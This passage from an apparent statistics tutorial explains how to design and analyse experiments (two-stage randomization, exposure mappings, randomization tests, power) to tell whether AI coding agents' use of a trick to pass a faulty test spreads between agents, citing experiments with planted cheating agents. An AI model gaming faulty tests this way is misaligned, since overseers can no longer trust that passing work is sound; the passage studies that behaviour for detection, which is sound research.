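at least when the saturations are symmetric around one half. Here *r* is the intracluster correlation, *p* is a saturation and *q* is the share of groups that have it. With half the groups at 25%, half at 75% and *r* = 0.1, the factor is 0.9 × 0.5 × 2.67 = 1.2, so the variance is 20% higher. With saturations of 10% and 90%, it is 2.5 times as high. The wide gap between saturations that makes spillover easy to see therefore makes the seed's own effect harder to measure. Seeding whole groups would still be worse.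 For groups of 20, the design with 25% and 75% has about 40% of the variance of an experiment that seeds all the members of a group or none.

The formula does not cover pure controls, because it compares seeded and unseeded agents within each group. Treating half the members of the treated groups, instead of all of them, makes it possible to measure spillover and only modestly reduces the precision of the total effect estimate. In Baird and colleagues' example, it raises the standard error from 0.087 to 0.097.

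A company could try to avoid these drawbacks by testing for spillover first and pooling all the unseeded agents if the test finds none. This can distort the error rate because the company would use the same data to choose the analysis and to run it. *Selective Randomization Inference for Interference* (2026) develops tests that account for the earlier choice.

### Influence between groups

The calculation assumes partial interference, meaning that agents influence others in their own group but not in other groups. Basse and Feller note that this assumption would fail in their study if friends from different households skipped school together. It would also fail if the coding groups shared a repository. If the trick spread through the repository to the control groups and raised their rate from 6% to 9%, the estimated spillover effect would fall from 12 percentage points to 9.

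The group draw lets the company check for this. Suppose the 40 groups form 20 pairs, each sharing a repository. If the company draws groups without regard to the pairs, about ten control groups will share a repository with a seeded group, and about ten with another control group. Chance decides which control groups have a seeded partner, so if the trick is clearly more common in those groups, it must be crossing between groups.

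In *Cluster-Randomized Trials with Cross-Cluster Interference*, Leung (2023) studies trials in which treating one group can affect people in other groups. The aim is to compare a population in which every group has the seeded saturation with one in which no group has seeds. In trials with villages, researchers sometimes drop everyone who lives near a boundary (a "fried-egg" design). Leung drops only people near a group with a different assignment, which loses fewer observations. For the company, this means keeping only the pairs in which both groups have seeds or neither does, which leaves about half of the 40 groups.

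The company would do better to randomize each pair as a unit. It could then use all 40 groups without mixing seeded and control groups in one repository, but it would have 20 independent units instead of 40. Leung proves that this trade-off is general. Using a few large clusters reduces the bias from influence across boundaries but increases the variance, and the best number of clusters depends on how quickly influence fades with distance. Agents have no geography, and Leung warns that clusters based on online connections would probably not satisfy the theory's assumptions.

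He and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026), in *A General Exposure-Mapping-Agnostic Framework for Causal Inference under Interference*, replace distance with a list of who can influence whom. Their example is a trial in South Africa that offered some communities a small payment for using a home HIV test. People were more likely to take the test if their relatives also had the offer, and families often spanned several communities. The estimators use the assignments of everyone on a person's list, including people in other groups, and remain unbiased even if some people on the list have no influence. A company can build such a list from its records of file and repository access, and should include any link it is unsure about. However, the lists must be reasonably short, because the method relies on some separation between groups. If all 800 agents write to one repository, every agent is on every list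 and no separation remains.

Agents within a group may also differ in how closely they are connected. *Higher-order Spillover Effects Under Partial Interference* (Xu and Forastiere, 2026) uses data from the Honduras trial to estimate spillover effects separately for people's direct contacts and for the contacts of those contacts.

### From spillover to contagion

Since spillover can occur without contagion, the company also has to record what each seeded agent did.

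In an average seeded group, 3 of the 5 seeded agents use the trick, compared with 0.3 expected at the control rate. Seeding adds 2.7 cases among these agents and 15 × 12% = 1.8 cases among the other 15. That is 1.8 / 2.7, or about 0.67 extra cases among unseeded agents for each extra case among seeded agents. This ratio measures contagion only if seeding affects the unseeded agents solely through the seeded agents' use of the trick. It also includes indirect spread, since an unseeded agent may have copied another unseeded agent.

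To test for contagion, the company should compare groups by the saturation they drew, not by how many seeded agents took up the trick, because the draws did not decide that number. Suppose the tempting version of the task leads 4 of the 5 seeded agents in a group to take up the trick, compared with 2 of the 5 in other groups, and also leads unseeded agents to use it 10% of the time instead of 2%. If the company compared these groups by uptake, each additional seeded agent using the trick would appear to add 4 percentage points to the rate among unseeded agents, even though no agent had influenced another.

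Take-up can depend on other agents. *Analysis of Randomized Experiments with Network Interference and Noncompliance* (2020) separates influence on whether people take a treatment from influence on what happens afterwards. A seeded agent might hesitate to use the trick until it reads that another seeded agent got away with it, so take-up could rise with saturation. The company should measure take-up separately at each saturation, because the 60% it found with five seeds may not hold for one.

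To test whether the behaviour matters, the company can randomize whether seeded agents have any opportunity to show it. It draws five agents in every group and gives them either the trick or the harmless text. It also gives them either the faulty test or a corrected one, which an honest program can pass. The other 15 agents always get the faulty test and the harmless text. All five chosen agents in a group get the same combination, and the group draw decides which. Suppose the other 15 agents then use the trick at these rates:

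| | Chosen agents get the harmless text | Chosen agents get the trick |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen agents get the corrected test | 6% | 8% |
| Chosen agents get the faulty test | 6% | 18% |

The top row shows a spillover of 2 points from seeded agents that had no reason to use the trick, probably because text from their instructions leaked into the notes file. The bottom row shows the full spillover of 12 points. The other 10 points arise only when the seeded agents have an opportunity to use the trick, which is strong evidence of contagion. The left-hand column is needed as a check because agents with a working test might write fewer complaints about the faulty one, and that alone could change what their groupmates do.

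Some of the 10 points could still come from seeded agents that encountered the faulty test and described the trick in the notes file without using it. The company can check its logs for such notes. If they are common, it can repeat the experiment with software that removes them before other agents read the file.

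## Randomizing exposure in a message network

Two-stage randomization needs groups that do not influence each other, and many systems have no such groups. If each of the company's 800 coding agents messages a different set of other agents, a chain of messages may connect any two of them. The company can still choose at random which agents to seed. This also randomizes which agents have a seeded neighbour, where a neighbour is any agent that can message them directly.

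### Four levels of exposure

An exposure mapping is a rule that takes the full list of seeded agents and one agent's links, and returns that agent's level of exposure. Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, use a mapping with four levels:

| | No seeded neighbour | At least one seeded neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Agent has no seed | No exposure | Indirect exposure |
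| Agent has a seed | Direct exposure | Direct and indirect exposure |

With 800 agents there are 2⁸⁰⁰ possible draws, and in principle an agent could behave differently under each. The mapping reduces these to four potential outcomes per agent by assuming that the draw affects an agent only through its exposure condition. Under this assumption, a second seeded neighbour has no additional effect, and neither does a seeded agent two links away. The spillover effect is the difference between an agent's outcomes under indirect exposure and no exposure, averaged over all agents. As in the group designs, it includes both contagion and text that leaks from a seeded agent's instructions.

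### Why well-connected agents need different weights

Suppose the company seeds each agent with probability 10%, and no agent influences another. Half of the agents have 2 neighbours and half have 12. The agents with 12 neighbours coordinate harder work and use the trick at a rate of 12%, compared with 4% for the others.

| | 2 neighbours | 12 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 400 | 400 |
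| Chance of indirect exposure | 0.9 × (1 − 0.9²) = 17.1% | 0.9 × (1 − 0.9¹²) = 64.6% |
| Chance of no exposure | 0.9 × 0.9² = 72.9% | 0.9 × 0.9¹² = 25.4% |
| Share that use the trick | 4% | 12% |

About 327 agents have indirect exposure, and 258 of them are well connected. About 393 agents have no exposure, and only 102 of them are well connected. Because of this difference in connections, 10.3% of the first group use the trick, compared with 6.1% of the second. A simple comparison would suggest a spillover of more than 4 percentage points where there is none. The company randomized the seeds, but an agent's chance of exposure still depends on how many links it has.

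The company knows those chances, because it designed the draw. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator uses them to correct the comparison. It divides each agent's outcome *Y*ᵢ by πᵢ(*d*), the agent's chance of getting exposure *d*, adds up the results for the agents that did get exposure *d*, and divides by the total number of agents *N*:

(1/*N*) Σ *Y*ᵢ / πᵢ(*d*).

In the example, an indirectly exposed agent with 2 neighbours counts as 1/0.171 = 5.8 agents, and one with 12 neighbours counts as 1.5. Both weighted averages then have a mean of 8% over possible draws, so the false spillover disappears.

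This estimator can swing widely. Suppose all of ten agents use the trick whatever happens, and each has a 20% chance of exposure. If three of them happen to be exposed instead of the expected two, the estimate is (3 / 0.2) / 10 = 150%. The Hájek estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of by *N*:

Σ [*Y*ᵢ / πᵢ(*d*)] / Σ [1 / πᵢ(*d*)].

It gives 100% here. It is slightly biased, but the added stability usually justifies this. In *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data*, Aronow, Eckles and colleagues (2020) found that it reduced the standard deviation of the estimated spillover effect by about a fifth in simulations on a network of 400 units.

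Aronow and Samii show that an unweighted comparison can be badly biased on real networks. They simulated experiments on the friendship networks of 144 American school classes, treating a tenth of the students each time. Having a treated friend raised a student's number of after-school activities by about 0.5. The unweighted comparison overstated this effect by 0.42, and none of its 95% confidence intervals in 500 simulations contained the true value. The weighted estimators had no visible bias.

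In a complicated network, the company can estimate the exposure probabilities by repeating the random draw on a computer and counting how often each agent gets each exposure. Aronow and Samii calculate that about 10,600 repetitions keep the relative bias below 0.5% if the smallest probability is 0.0005. An agent with no links can never have a seeded neighbour, so the company has to leave it out of the analysis.

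### Assigning neighbours together

Weighting works poorly when the exposure of interest is rare. Suppose the company wants to know what would happen if it gave every agent a patch. The agents that best represent this situation have the patch and have only patched neighbours. If each agent has six neighbours and the company decides whether to patch each agent by a separate coin toss, an agent has a (1/2)⁷ = 1/128 chance of qualifying. Only about 6 of 800 agents would qualify, each with a weight of 128.

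Ugander, Karrer and colleagues (2013), in *Graph Cluster Randomization*, propose dividing the network into clusters of closely linked units and tossing one coin per cluster. If an agent and its six neighbours all lie in two clusters, only two coins have to come up heads for all seven to be treated. The probability of this rises to 1/4, so about 200 of 800 such agents would qualify. In general the probability is (1/2)ˢ, where *s* is the number of clusters that contain the agent or one of its neighbours. With independent coins, the variance of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator can grow exponentially with the number of neighbours. Ugander and colleagues prove that well-chosen clusters make it grow only linearly, provided that the number of units within reach does not increase too fast with each extra link.

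The drawback is that all agents in a cluster get the same assignment. If the clusters have 20 agents each, the company tosses 40 coins instead of 800. Ugander and colleagues calculate the effect on variance for a ring in which each unit has two neighbours. Clusters of three reduce the variance by about 36% compared with independent assignment. By the same formula, clusters of 20 increase it by about 63%, because the reduction in independent assignments outweighs the gain in exposure.

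The placement of cluster boundaries also gives some agents a low probability of full exposure, meaning that they and all their neighbours are treated. Ugander and Yin (2020), in *Randomized Graph Cluster Randomization*, give an example with two units. One lies well inside a cluster and has a probability of 1/2, while the other touches five clusters and has a probability of 1/32. Their weights are the inverses of these probabilities, 2 and 32, and the variance rises with the total, 34. A second way of dividing the network swaps the two probabilities. If the experimenter picks one of the two divisions at random, both units have a probability of 17/64, and the total weight falls to about 7.5. Ugander and Yin therefore recommend drawing the clusters at random before drawing the treatments. They note that with a single fixed division, the variance is often too large for the estimate to be useful,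 and that when spillover is weak, the errors can exceed those of independent assignment.

### Why treating everyone does not isolate spillover

Ugander and colleagues designed their method to compare a network where every unit is treated with one where none is. That comparison suits a company deciding whether to roll out a patch. It does not show whether a behaviour spreads, because the entire difference could come from the agents' own seeds, as it could when whole groups are seeded.

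To measure spillover, the company has to hold an agent's own seed fixed and vary its neighbours' seeds. Cluster assignment makes this harder because the only unseeded agents with seeded neighbours are at the edges of unseeded clusters. The company could instead leave a random quarter of the agents in each seeded cluster unseeded, as in the two-stage design, and compare them with agents deep inside unseeded clusters.

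Another option is to compare the total effect with the gap between treated and untreated agents in one mixed network. Without interference, the two should agree on average. Shirani and Bayati (2025) made this comparison in *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, using nearly 20,000 agents linked by a real Twitter follower network. Treated agents got a message that urged them to vote and named accounts they followed that planned to vote. Intentions to vote were about 4 points higher when every agent got the message than when none did. The gap within the mixed network was consistently smaller, which Shirani and Bayati attribute to spillover.

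Timing may explain part of the shortfall. In the mixed network, half of the agents that received the message got it only in the last 10 of 30 rounds, and the message's effect grew over time. Starting all treated agents at the same time in a mixed network would remove this difference.

### One planted cheater among 256 agents

Vaid tested whether cheating on a faulty test spreads through a network. Experiment 14 had 12 networks of 256 agents each. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. The other 191 agents were live, and each saw the code its six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, without labels showing whether the system had accepted it.

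Some networks were lattices, where an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of one another. In the others, Vaid reshuffled the links at random. The planted honest agents either stayed silent or posted warnings that the test was faulty.

On the first of two problems, cheating rose from 11% of live agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. It reached 34% in the networks with random links and 26% in the lattices, but the experiment had little power to detect a difference between them. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions by live agents was a cheat, although these networks also had a planted cheater. Whether cheating spreads from one agent therefore depends heavily on the problem, and two problems are too few to estimate how often it spreads.

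Vaid's main evidence that cheating spreads between neighbours is that 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But nobody randomized which agents saw cheating, either here or in Vaid's live teams. Pooling different problems, conditions and rounds could therefore produce a gap between the two groups even if no agent copied another.

This can explain only a limited part of the gap. The live agents in a network had the same model and instructions, so if they ignored their neighbours, those with and without a cheating neighbour should have cheated at about the same rate within any one network and round. The 44% would then be an average of the rates in separate networks and rounds, and could not exceed the highest of them. The highest average that Vaid gives for a type of network is 34%, so some individual networks would have had to go well above that. Some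 copying seems likely, though a local common cause could also contribute, such as warnings that reached only some parts of a network.

The 2% is harder to interpret. In the first round, about 21 of the 191 live agents in a network cheated, and at most 6 of them could have seen the planted cheat. So at least 15 of the other 185, or 8%, cheated without a cheating neighbour. The 2% must include agents from conditions or rounds with much less cheating, and may include the second problem, where nobody cheated. For example, if 2,000 agents on the first problem had no cheating neighbour and 5% of them cheated, adding 3,000 agents from the second problem would lower the rate to 2%.

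Those early cases also mean that most of the first round's cheating did not come from the planted cheater. Experiment 13 suggests that it came from reading about teammates' failures. Vaid gave agents either an empty record or the code of six honest teammates, all of which had failed the faulty test. With an empty record, team size made little difference, as 0 of 155 agents cheated in teams of 7 and 2 of 159 in teams of 256. After seeing six honest failures, 14% cheated, even though nobody had shown them a cheat. This is a spillover from teammates' failures rather than contagion of cheating, and it is large enough to account for the 11% in the first round of Experiment 14.

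If each round's agents had only reacted to honest failures, cheating would probably have stayed near that level instead of nearly tripling. But agents might also have become more willing to cheat after several rounds of failure, without copying anyone. Vaid reports no network without a planted cheater, which would show how much cheating rises for such reasons. Vaid also doesn't describe the cheater's position as random. This matters less in the lattices, where every position has the same pattern of links, than in the networks with random links.

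The comparison between warned and silent networks is more reliable, because the experimenter decided which networks got warnings. After three rounds, 12% of agents cheated in the warned networks, compared with 30% in the silent ones. The numbers of agents imply that each figure comes from four networks, so the comparison has only eight independent observations, even though it covers more than 1,500 agents. A warning may make its readers less susceptible, and it may also leave fewer cheats for their neighbours to read. The 18-point difference combines both effects.

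### Distance from a randomly placed seed

A stronger version of Experiment 14 would randomize the presence and position of the first cheater. The company would build many networks, pick one position in each at random, and toss a coin to decide whether the agent planted there cheats or submits honest code. The analyst would then compare live agents at the same distance from the chosen position, in the same round, in networks with and without a planted cheater.

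Agents see only their neighbours' code from the previous round, so influence can travel at most one link per round. This gives a pattern that common causes are unlikely to imitate. In a lattice like Vaid's, the results might be:

| Links from the chosen position | Agents at this distance | Extra cheating, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 30 points | 32 points | 33 points |
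| 2 | 12 | 0 | 10 points | 15 points |
| 3 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 4 points |

Each figure is the cheating rate in networks with a planted cheater minus the rate in networks without one. A difficult problem or repeated failure would raise cheating in both kinds of network, so the subtraction would remove its effect. If agents three links away from the planted cheater already cheated more in round 1, the company should look for a channel missing from its map.

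Lattices suit this test better than random links. In a network with random links, up to 30 agents are two links from a given agent and up to 150 are three links away, so the behaviour could reach much of a 256-agent network by round 3 and leave few distant agents to compare. Drawing the position the same way in every network keeps the comparison fair when some agents have more links than others, since well-connected agents tend to be closer to any chosen position.

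Only six agents per network can respond in the first round, and fewer if some of them are planted, so the company would need many networks or several seeds placed far apart in each.

Aronow and Samii's analysis of a programme against conflict among students shows why it helps to have networks without seeds. The programme was introduced in 28 of 56 schools, where participants were chosen by lot from the eligible students. The outcome was whether a student wore a wristband supporting the programme. Compared with eligible students in the other schools, non-participants in the programme schools were about 15 percentage points more likely to wear one if a friend took part, and about 6 points more likely if none did. The second figure is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. But if it is right, comparing students only within the programme schools would have given an effect of about 10 points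 for having a participating friend, instead of 15.

### When the mapping is wrong

Contagion can easily invalidate the four-level mapping. Suppose that among unseeded agents, the trick is used by 20% of those with a seeded neighbour, 12% of those two links from a seed and 6% of those further away. The mapping groups the last two as "no exposure". If they are equally common, the baseline is 9% rather than 6%, and the estimated spillover is 11 percentage points rather than 14.

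Even with a wrong mapping, the estimate describes a real difference. Aronow and Samii prove that the Horvitz–Thompson estimator then measures an average over all the situations the mapping groups together, weighted by how often random assignment produces each one. The estimate therefore depends on the experiment's design as well as on the agents. For example, seeding 20% of agents instead of 10% would change how many "unexposed" agents are two links from a seed, and so would change the estimate.

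Aronow and colleagues simulated a network in which effects travelled two links, and estimated the effect of treating everyone instead of no one. The estimate was 44% too low when the analysis ignored interference and 9% too low when it allowed for interference only from direct neighbours. Allowing for two links removed the shortfall but increased the estimate's standard deviation by about a fifth, because fewer units fell into each exposure level.

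The company can therefore add levels for more distant seeds, or for two or more seeded neighbours, until too few agents fall into each level to estimate its effect. It can also restrict the analysis to the first round after seeding, before anything can travel more than one link. The next section describes tests that can show whether a mapping is wrong.

### When nobody knows the links

All these methods need a map of who can message whom. Shirani and Bayati (2023), in *Causal Message Passing for Experiments with Unknown and General Network Interference*, propose a method that uses changes over time instead. In their model, each unit's next outcome is a weighted sum of contributions from all units, and each contribution depends on a unit's last outcome and its treatments. The weights are unknown. But in a large population, under assumptions about how the weights vary, the average outcome follows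 a simple equation from one period to the next. A basic version is

*m*ₜ = δ + *a*πₜ + *b m*ₜ₋₁,

where *m*ₜ is the share of agents that show the behaviour in period *t* and πₜ is the share that have seeds. The experimenter raises πₜ in steps, estimates δ, *a* and *b* from the averages, and uses them to predict what would happen with every agent seeded or none.

Suppose δ = 0.04, *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.5, and a seed directly affects only the agent that has it. With no seeds, the share of agents showing the behaviour settles at 0.04 / 0.5 = 8%. With every agent seeded, it settles at 0.14 / 0.5 = 28%, so the total effect is 20 points. If the company seeds half the agents, 23% of the seeded agents and 13% of the others show the behaviour. This 10-point gap is only half the total effect, because past behaviour raises the share equally in both groups.

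However, this does not show that the behaviour spreads. The coefficient *b* would also be 0.5 if agents never influenced each other but tended to repeat their own past behaviour, because the averages would be the same. The method estimates a total effect and cannot identify which agent influenced which. It also assumes that the rules of influence stay the same, so if a provider updates the model just as the company raises the share of seeds, the estimated effect of the seeds could include the effect of the update.

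*Validating Causal Message Passing Against Network-Aware Methods on Real Experiments* (Tan, Shirani and colleagues, 2026) compared causal message passing with a method that uses the network's links, on two field experiments with about 7,000 and 4,000 units. The two methods agreed on the direction of the effect for every outcome, and on statistical significance for the main one. The true effects are unknown, so both methods could be wrong in the same way.

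Experimenters can run a stricter test on a population of agents, because they can run the same population once with everyone treated and again with no one treated. Overman, Shirani and Bayati (2026), in *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems*, did this with 200 Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents on a simulated dating forum. Half played optimistic people and half cynical bots. The treatment replaced one of the four discussions an agent saw with a couple's success story. With treatment, the "people" engaged with 0.505 more discussions and the "bots" with 0.418 fewer, so the average effect was only 0.043.

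The estimate from causal message passing was close to that average, which combined two large, opposite effects. Similarly, a company could find that a note about a trick had almost no average effect if some of its agents copied the trick and others reacted against it. Overman and colleagues recovered the effect on the "people" by adding an estimate of how likely each account was to be a "person". A company usually knows which model and prompt each agent has, so it can estimate the effect on each kind of agent directly.

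## Significance tests and sample size

Suppose the company tests six groups of 20 agents, three with shared notes files and three with private ones. In the groups with shared files, 9, 6 and 5 agents use the trick, compared with 3, 2 and 1 in the groups with private files. Groups differ by chance even under the same treatment, so a randomization test calculates how often the random assignment would produce a gap at least this wide if the type of file had no effect.

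### Reassigning six groups

The null hypothesis, which the company will try to reject, is that the type of file has no effect on the number of cases in any group. If that is true, the group with nine cases would also have had nine with private files, and the company knows what it would have seen under every other assignment. The six counts would stay the same, and only the labels "shared" and "private" would move.

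There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six groups are "shared". For each one, the company calculates the average count in the "shared" groups minus the average in the "private" groups. The actual assignment gives 6.7 − 2 = 4.7. Only one other assignment, its exact reverse, gives a gap at least as wide in either direction. The two-sided p-value is the share of assignments with a gap at least that wide, which is 2/20, or 0.10.

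No result from six groups could have given a lower value, because the actual assignment and its reverse always count. The minimum falls quickly as groups are added:

| Groups in each condition | Possible assignments | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

An experiment that compares three groups with three others cannot reach the usual threshold of 0.05, however large the effect is. Zheng and colleagues ran into this limit when they repeated part of their study without the software that summarizes agents' memories. The estimated effects were larger than in the main experiment, but with three runs per condition both p-values were 0.10. They had the same problem with five other models, so they combined the results. The average effect of talking was positive in all five, which would happen by chance one time in 32 (a one-sided p-value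 of 0.031).

With 20 groups in each condition there are about 138 billion possible assignments, so the company would draw 10,000 at random instead of listing them all. The p-value estimated from these draws has a standard error of at most 0.005.

The reassignments have to follow the rules of the original draw. If the company had arranged the six groups in three pairs and given one group in each pair a shared file, only eight assignments would have been possible, and the smallest p-value would have been 0.25.

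The test remains valid when behaviour has common causes. If some groups have a tempting version of the task, they keep it in every reassignment, so the test already accounts for the chance that most of those groups were assigned to the same condition.

### Testing for spillover alone

A null hypothesis is sharp if it determines every unit's outcome under every possible assignment. The hypothesis that the treatment has no effect at all is sharp but of little use in a seeding experiment. The company expects seeds to affect the agents that have them, so rejecting this null would not show that anything spread.

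The company wants to test a weaker claim, that an agent's behaviour does not depend on which other agents have seeds. This null hypothesis implies that an honest unseeded agent would have stayed honest whichever other agents had seeds. It is not sharp, because it does not determine what that agent would have done with a seed of its own. Reassigning all the seeds would therefore leave many outcomes unknown.

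*A General Method for Detecting Interference Between Units in Randomized Experiments* (Aronow, 2012) proposed a conditional test that avoids this problem and used it to detect interference in an experiment on mailings to American voters. *Exact P-values for Network Interference* (Athey, Eckles and Imbens, 2015) extended the approach to many other hypotheses about networks.

Suppose agents work in pairs and the company seeds some of them at random. The analyst picks one focal agent from each pair and uses only the focal agents' outcomes. The analyst then randomly reassigns the seeds among the partners, without changing which focal agents are seeded. If behaviour does not spread between partners, the focal agents' outcomes would be the same under every reassignment. The analyst can therefore measure the gap in outcomes between focal agents with seeded partners and those with unseeded partners,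 and count how often a reassignment gives a gap at least as wide as the one observed. If both agents in a pair were focal, neither one's seeding could be reassigned, so the pair would add nothing to the test.

Athey and colleagues require the analyst to pick the focal units without looking at the assignment, which can waste data. In the Philadelphia trial, where a letter named one child in a household, this method often picks the named child, whose absences carry no information about spillover. *Conditional randomization tests of causal effects with interference between units* (Basse, Feller and Toulis, 2017) proves that the analyst may instead pick one child at random from those not named in a letter. The analyst then only has to shuffle the labels "letter" and "no letter" between households. Across 100 random choices of focal children, this test rejected the null of no spillover 92% of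 the time, compared with 66% for the older method.

The p-value depends on which focal units the analyst draws, so the company should commit to one draw before it sees the results. One focal agent per group would be too few for groups of 20. In the two-stage example, 18% of unseeded agents in seeded groups used the trick, compared with 6% in control groups. With one focal agent from each of 40 groups, a typical result would be that 4 of the 20 focal agents in seeded groups used the trick, compared with 1 of the 20 in control groups, which gives a p-value of 0.34.

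The company can instead use all 15 unseeded agents in each seeded group and a random 15 of the 20 agents in each control group. Shuffling the group labels is still valid because randomly leaving out 5 of the 20 agents in a control group matches randomly choosing 5 of the 20 to seed in a seeded group. With the variation between groups assumed in that example, the p-value falls to about 0.004.

Other tests avoid a fixed set of focal units. *Imputation-based randomization tests for randomized experiments with interference* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) fills in the unknown outcomes many times and averages the resulting p-values. In the paper's simulations, this method detected effects more often than existing tests, but its guarantee against false positives holds only for large samples. *Unconditional Randomization Tests for Interference* (2024) develops tests that redraw every unit's treatment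 with the original probabilities.

### Comparing individual and cluster assignment

Another test compares the estimated effects from two ways of assigning the same treatment, which would agree on average if there were no interference. Suppose a patch lowers an agent's use of the trick by 4 points, and by up to 10 more in proportion to the share of its contacts that also have the patch. If the company assigns the patch to individual agents, patched and unpatched agents have about equally many patched contacts, and the estimated effect is 4 points. If it assigns the patch to whole clusters, and 40% of an agent's contacts are in its own cluster, the estimate is about 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 8 points.

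Pouget-Abadie, Saint-Jacques and colleagues (2017), in *Testing for arbitrary interference on experimentation platforms*, turned this comparison into a single experiment. They randomly divide the clusters into two arms, then assign the treatment by individual in one arm and by whole cluster in the other. The test does not require knowing who influences whom. Badly chosen clusters make interference harder to detect but do not cause false positives.

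They applied the test to a new method of ranking posts on LinkedIn, with 3,000 clusters and several million users in each arm. Two months after launch, the two estimates differed with a p-value of 0.048. The same comparison on data from before the launch gave 0.68, as expected when nobody has received the treatment. The evidence is fairly weak for such a large experiment, partly because only 28% of the links between users lay within clusters. The company's groups share no links, so a two-stage experiment would test for spillover more directly. Comparing the two estimates is more useful for a large message network with unclear boundaries.

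### Testing an exposure mapping

Conditional tests can also check an exposure mapping, such as the rule that it matters only whether an agent has a seeded neighbour, not how many. Hoshino and Yanagi (2023) test such a rule against a finer one, such as one that uses the exact number of seeded neighbours, in *Randomization Test for the Specification of Interference Structure*.

The analyst picks some focal agents and redraws the seeds as the design allows, keeping only the draws in which every focal agent stays at its original level under the simple rule. For example, an agent with one seeded neighbour may have three in a redraw, but not zero. If the simple rule is right, the focal agents' behaviour would not change from one redraw to another, and any link between their behaviour and the number of seeded neighbours should be no stronger in the real data than in most redraws. If the link is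 much stronger in the real data, the number of seeded neighbours matters.

The number of redraws that qualify may be very small. If each of 50 focal agents had a 65% chance of staying at its level, independently of the rest, only about one redraw in two billion would keep all 50 at their levels. The analyst then has to use fewer focal agents or construct suitable redraws directly. *A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Randomization Tests of Causal Effects Under General Interference* (2019) gives an algorithm for finding workable sets of units and assignments.

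Hoshino and Yanagi applied their test to an experiment on farmers' insurance and to the programme against conflict in schools. They found spillover in both, and concluded that whether someone has at least one treated peer may summarize the spillover well. Failing to reject this simple rule does not prove it correct, since the test may have had too little data.

The same approach can detect overlooked channels. Athey and colleagues describe a test of whether a second network matters once the first is held fixed. The company could hold constant the seeds of the focal agents and of every agent that messages them, and reassign seeds among agents that share only a repository with them. If the focal agents' behaviour correlates with those seeds, the trick is probably spreading through the repository.

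### What 800 agents are worth

The intraclass correlation, ρ, also called the intracluster correlation, is the share of the variance that lies between groups. At ρ = 0, agents in the same group are no more alike than agents in different groups, and at ρ = 1, all agents in a group behave the same.

If each group has *m* agents and the total variance is σ², the average of one group has variance

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*m*] = (σ²/*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

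The first factor on the right is the variance for *m* independent agents. The second is the design effect, which is how many times larger the variance is because the agents are alike. With groups of 20 and ρ = 0.2, it is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. When the company assigns whole groups to conditions, its 800 agents therefore provide as much information as about 167 independent agents (800/4.8).

With a design effect of 4.8, treating all 800 agents as independent would produce a false positive in about 37% of experiments where there was no effect, instead of 5%. When Zheng and colleagues compared agents that had only a private brief with agents that had none, the p-value was 0.014 with agents as the unit of analysis and 0.125 with runs.

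A high ρ is not evidence of contagion. In the trigger account of the 800 coding agents, half of the groups have a 40% rate and half have a rate of zero, so the variance between groups is 0.04 and the total variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. This gives ρ = 0.04 / 0.16 = 0.25, even though no agent influences another. In Zheng and colleagues' data, the highest estimate of ρ was 0.13, and it came from agents that had never talked to each other. That estimate comes from only five runs, so it may be partly noise.

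### More groups or larger groups

The design effect shows why extra groups usually help more than extra agents in each group. With ρ = 0.2, the company could divide its 800 agents in these ways:

| Groups | Agents per group | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 | 20.8 | 38 |
| 40 | 20 | 4.8 | 167 |
| 80 | 10 | 2.8 | 286 |
| 160 | 5 | 1.8 | 444 |

A group of any size counts as at most 1/ρ independent agents, which is five here. *Experimenting in Equilibrium* (2019) gives an extreme example of a platform with 200 million customers in 100 countries. If the platform randomizes by country, its effective sample size is at most 100.

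Groups also have a fixed cost, such as restoring a repository and starting a test server. Let *c* be that cost divided by the cost of running one agent. For a fixed budget, the variance is smallest when

*m* = √[*c*(1 − ρ)/ρ].

If starting a group costs as much as running nine agents, and ρ = 0.2, the best group size is √(9 × 4) = 6. The budget for 40 groups of 20 would then pay for 77 groups of 6, and the standard error would fall by about 15%.

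This formula assumes that ρ and the effect are the same at every group size. Contagion can make both vary with size, so the company should still test groups of its usual size and spend any extra money on more groups.

### Calculating the sample size

Power is the chance that an experiment detects an effect of a given size. For the usual 80% power and a threshold of 0.05, a comparison of two sets of groups needs about

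*n* = 7.84 × (*s*₁² + *s*₀²)/δ²

groups in each set. Here δ is the effect to be detected, and *s*₁ and *s*₀ are the standard deviations of the group averages. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines the significance threshold with the power.

If the standard deviations are 15 and 7 points, as in the two-stage example, detecting a spillover of 12 points takes about 15 groups on each side. Detecting a spillover of 6 points takes about 60, because halving the effect quadruples the number of groups needed. The company has 20 groups on each side, so it can reliably detect only spillovers of about 10 points or more.

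Jiang and colleagues derive formulas for experiments with several saturations. The experimenter supplies the saturations, the share of groups at each, the typical group size, the total variance and the intraclass correlation. The last two usually come from a pilot. They used the Indian insurance trial as a pilot for a future study of effects of 5 percentage points on hospital visits:

| Outcome | Intraclass correlation | Villages for direct effects | Villages for spillover effects |
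|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital visits, midway survey | 0.42 | 803 | 2,230 |
| Hospital visits, final survey | 0.11 | 400 | 857 |

Measuring spillover takes more villages than measuring the direct effect, partly because every spillover comparison used villages with the middle saturation, and the trial had few of them. An experiment large enough to measure the effect of a seed on its own agent can therefore be far too small to measure spread.

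These simplified formulas also assume that outcomes vary by the same amount at every saturation, which is unlikely under contagion, so the company should also simulate its experiment. To do so, it uses pilot rates to generate artificial results for every group, runs the planned test on them, and repeats both steps thousands of times. The share of repetitions with a significant result estimates the test's power.

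In simple cases the power can be calculated exactly. Suppose the trick catches on in a third of seeded groups, whatever their size, and never in control groups. With 800 agents in all, and a randomization test on the number of groups where it catches on, the power is:

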